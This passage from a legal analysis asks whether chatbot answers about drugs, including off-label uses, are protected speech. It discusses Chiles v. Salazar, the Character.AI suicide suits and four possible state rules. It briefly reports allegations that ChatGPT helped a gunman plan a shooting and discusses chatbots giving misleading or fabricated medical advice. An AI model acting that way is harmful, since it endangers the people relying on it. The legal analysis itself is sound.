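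Conway declined to dismiss the case before the parties had gathered evidence. She didn't hold that AI output is unprotected, and other courts don't have to follow her. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits. Six months later, Columbia Journalism Review wrote that courts had yet to give definitive guidance.

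Courts may decide whether AI output is protected speech in cases that don't involve medical advice. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (October 2026) reports that a widow told a federal court the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in pictures. Masnick and Gellis defend that suit in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of blog posts, because they consider the law badly drafted and far too broad.

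A federal court in San Jose has also ruled that technology companies' recommendations of content aren't protected speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the decision. States might cite the ruling against a chatbot that recommends a drug, but it may not help them much, because picking a video for someone to watch is different from writing a paragraph of advice.

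### *Chiles v. Salazar*

The most important recent decision about medical speech, the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 31, 2026), concerned a human counselor. The justices considered a 2019 Colorado law that prohibits licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" with minors. The law covers any practice or treatment intended to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to reduce same-sex attraction. It expressly lets counselors offer acceptance and support, and assist someone undergoing gender transition. A counselor who breaks the law risks a fine, probation or the loss of her license.

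Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who treats clients only by talking with them, wanted to help young clients who wanted to reduce unwanted attractions or feel more at ease with their bodies. She did not object to Colorado's ban on physical techniques such as electric shocks. Two lower courts refused to block the law. They saw talk therapy as professional conduct, so Colorado only had to show that its law was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim.

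The Supreme Court reversed by 8 to 1. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to Chiles, discriminated based on viewpoint, because it let her help a gay client accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. Calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. The Court sent the case back for much stricter review. Under strict scrutiny, which normally applies to laws that target the content of speech, the government must prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test. The decision left in place Colorado's ban on physical techniques.

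Gorsuch accepted that some laws affecting professionals' speech don't normally face strict scrutiny:

- **Factual disclosures:** A law may make speakers disclose factual, noncontroversial information in commercial speech.
- **Speech tied to conduct:** A law may restrict speech that is closely bound up with a crime, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag in protest.
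- **Informed consent:** A state may require doctors to explain a procedure and its risks, since operating on a patient without consent would be an assault.
- **Malpractice:** A patient may sue over bad care, but has to prove that the professional breached a duty and caused an injury.

Colorado could not use the second exception because Chiles's clients wanted to do something lawful, and the state had conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give them the same advice. Off-label prescribing is also lawful.

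Gorsuch also refused to let the prevailing standard of care set the limits of what professionals may say. Under Colorado's theory, a state could have forbidden counselors to affirm their gay clients when psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a mental disorder.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately about laws that restrict speech on a subject without favoring one side. She wrote that such a law would raise "a different and more difficult question", which she left for a later case. Medical care usually involves talking, so rules about care will often refer to what the professional says, and some of those rules may pose little danger of censorship.

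Justice Jackson dissented. She would give less protection to what health professionals tell their own patients, within their expertise, to provide care. In her view, patients go to professionals for their competence and can't sort through medical debates themselves. She saw Colorado's law as a ban on a treatment the state considered harmful, with only an incidental effect on Chiles's speech. She argued that medical regulation always takes sides, and that no one would object, for instance, if a state required doctors to discourage smoking but not to encourage it. She feared that the ruling might make treatments delivered through speech "effectively unregulatable".

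### What *Chiles* means for AI

NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* applies the ruling directly to AI. It argues that a legislature can't avoid the First Amendment by calling a ban on certain AI recommendations a regulation of business conduct. It also presents the decision as a warning against state bills that would prohibit particular outputs or require particular disclosures based on what regulators consider the expert consensus.

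Critics think the decision already goes too far for human professionals. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts many challenges to limits on what professionals may tell patients and clients. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that Gorsuch recast a judgment about medical harm as viewpoint discrimination. Another Bloomberg Government commentary, *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door*, instead welcomes the ruling as a victory for patients as well as doctors.

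The opinion supports NetChoice's argument about labels, since a state that banned chatbots from suggesting Cestramide for migraine couldn't defend the ban just by calling the answer "treatment". But nobody disputed that Chiles herself was speaking, so the decision doesn't settle the question Conway left open in *Garcia*. NetChoice also treats required disclosures much like bans, although the Supreme Court kept a more lenient test for factual disclosures. By NetChoice's own account, the decision only clarified existing doctrine, which makes it a weak basis for a new rule about machines.

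The opinion also doesn't support the worst fears for medical regulation. Notice & Comment's *Chiles v. Salazar*, a post on an administrative law blog, concludes that malpractice suits appear to survive, as does discipline of professionals whose words harmed a patient. States can presumably still limit which drugs doctors prescribe, since writing a prescription is an act as well as a statement. The critics have a stronger case about general rules that forbid a category of advice before anyone has been hurt. Those rules are now much easier to challenge, at least when they favor one side of a medical dispute.

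### Why a developer may have more protection than a drug company

The owner of a general chatbot isn't trying to sell Cestramide, so the chatbot's answer probably isn't commercial speech. Charging for a subscription doesn't change this, any more than it does for a newspaper. If the answer counts as speech at all, a ban on it would face strict scrutiny. If the maker of Cestramide published the same sentence, it would usually get only the weaker protection of the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech.

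The gap is widest when the answer is misleading, as the Cestramide answer may be because it omits the third trial. The First Amendment does not protect a drug company's misleading claim, and FDA can act before anyone is injured. Outside commercial speech, even a false statement can be protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to recognize a general exception for false statements. If a general chatbot gave the same one-sided answer to a million patients, the government would therefore have to prove something like fraud or find another recognized ground for acting.

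The drug company is nonetheless more likely to have checked the sentence, because it has the trial data and a medical department. The developer may never have looked at any answer about Cestramide. The AI's answer could thus receive stronger protection than the company's statement, even if nobody had reviewed it.

Courts have reasons to hold a drug's seller to a stricter standard than an AI developer with no stake in the drug. The seller profits from exaggeration and can usually verify claims about its own product, whereas the developer lacks the motive to exaggerate. A government that could punish any misleading medical statement would also have power over patients' forums and medical journals. But the comparison with forums is imperfect, because a forum reader knows she is getting one person's experience, while a chatbot gives her a fluent answer fitted to her own symptoms.

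The developer's advantage shrinks if the drug's maker pays for the answer, and it doesn't extend to a company that sells the drug or to the developer's own advertising.

### Testing four possible rules

The table estimates how closely a court would examine four rules a state might adopt to protect patients who ask chatbots about drugs, assuming that AI answers count as speech. If they don't, the state would probably need to show only that its rule is rational.

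| Rule | Drug company's chatbot | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on mentioning unapproved uses | Intermediate scrutiny or stricter | Strict scrutiny |
| Duty to state that a use is unapproved | Lenient review | Uncertain; lenient only if the answer counts as commercial speech |
| Premarket review of the software | Uncertain; depends on what officials review | Uncertain; strict if officials review opinions |
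| Damages for negligent advice | Ordinary tort law | Mostly ordinary tort law, but less certain for general information |

#### A ban on mentioning unapproved uses

The state would argue that this rule is neutral because it depends on what FDA has approved, not on anyone's opinion. Patients can't easily weigh conflicting trials. The state could also cite Kagan's suggestion that neutral rules about medical speech may deserve less strict review.

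A rule covering every mention of an unapproved use would be fairly neutral, but it would prevent the chatbot from warning a patient that Cestramide is unproven for migraine. If the rule covered only recommendations, the chatbot could give that warning but couldn't suggest the drug for migraine. This version makes more medical sense, but it favors one side, much as Colorado's law did.

A ban on AI-generated advice about off-label prescriptions would probably fail a First Amendment challenge. In *Conant v. Walters* (2002), a federal appeals court stopped the government from punishing doctors who recommended marijuana, even though federal law prohibited patients from having it. Banning advice about off-label prescriptions would be harder to justify because those prescriptions are lawful. The state could also protect patients by requiring a disclosure instead.

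#### A duty to state that a use is unapproved

This rule would make the chatbot add a sentence such as "FDA has not approved Cestramide for migraine". The state can point out that the sentence is factual and easy to verify, and that the developer may still say whatever it likes about the evidence. The rule would also give patients more information, which is consistent with the argument from listeners' rights.

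But the lenient test applies to commercial speech, and the general chatbot isn't selling anything. Informed consent may not justify requiring a disclosure from it either. A neurologist about to prescribe Cestramide could probably be required to explain its status, because her explanation is part of treating the patient. The chatbot isn't treating anyone in that sense. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a notice that California required in certain pregnancy clinics, partly because the clinics had to post it whether or not anyone was having a procedure.

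A developer could also argue that the sentence is true but misleading. A cancer patient might read "not approved" as "not recommended" even when her oncologist is following a national guideline. The state could address this by letting the chatbot explain that off-label use is legal and sometimes standard. It would also have to allow for honest mistakes, since older models were poor at telling approved uses from unapproved ones. A short, accurate disclosure with room for explanation seems the most defensible rule that applies before anyone is hurt, even under a stricter test.

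#### Premarket review of the software

A state or FDA could require evidence that medical software is safe before its release. The government's best argument is that it would be testing a product's performance, as it does with other medical devices. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, without dictating her point of view. A review modeled on a licensing exam, along the lines FDA is considering, could fit that description. It might check whether the software cites clinical trials that don't exist or fails to account for a patient's pregnancy.

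The best objection is that this product works by producing sentences, so officials would be reviewing speech before anyone may read it. Courts call this a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed the licensing of films only with safeguards such as a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A months-long review of a chatbot would have trouble meeting those conditions.

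The outcome probably depends on what the reviewers may reject. They would have a reasonable case for refusing software that regularly recommends fatal doses. If they refused a model because it discussed Cestramide for migraine, the review would amount to the ban on unapproved uses. Review would also be harder to justify for a general chatbot than for a hospital's treatment software, because delaying the chatbot would also hold back its answers about history and politics.

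#### Damages for negligent advice

Of the four rules, this one has the most direct support in *Chiles*. The Supreme Court contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, whose proof requirements can leave "breathing room for protected speech". Notice & Comment observes that free speech doctrine tends to favor compensation for specific injuries over licensing rules and injunctions. A patient who sues over careless advice must prove that it injured her, and she seeks compensation rather than the suppression of an opinion.

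The developer's best reply is that malpractice law developed around the relationship between professionals and their patients, while a chatbot is not a professional and has no such relationship with its users. The developer can also cite the mushroom book ruling, which protected a publisher. The First Amendment applies to tort suits too. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out a damages award against protesters who had picketed near a soldier's funeral. A jury that dislikes unconventional medicine could punish a developer for the views in its chatbot's answers while claiming to punish carelessness.

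Liability for damages can also have the effect of a general rule. Notice & Comment suggests that malpractice insurers may restrict conversion therapists or charge them more, which would achieve some of what Colorado wanted without a ban. An insurer could likewise tell an AI developer to block every off-label suggestion, including medically sound ones.

A court can limit these dangers by asking how personal the advice was. A patient who followed a chatbot's detailed schedule for stopping her seizure drug would have a much stronger claim than one who read that Cestramide "may reduce the number of attacks" and asked her neurologist about it.
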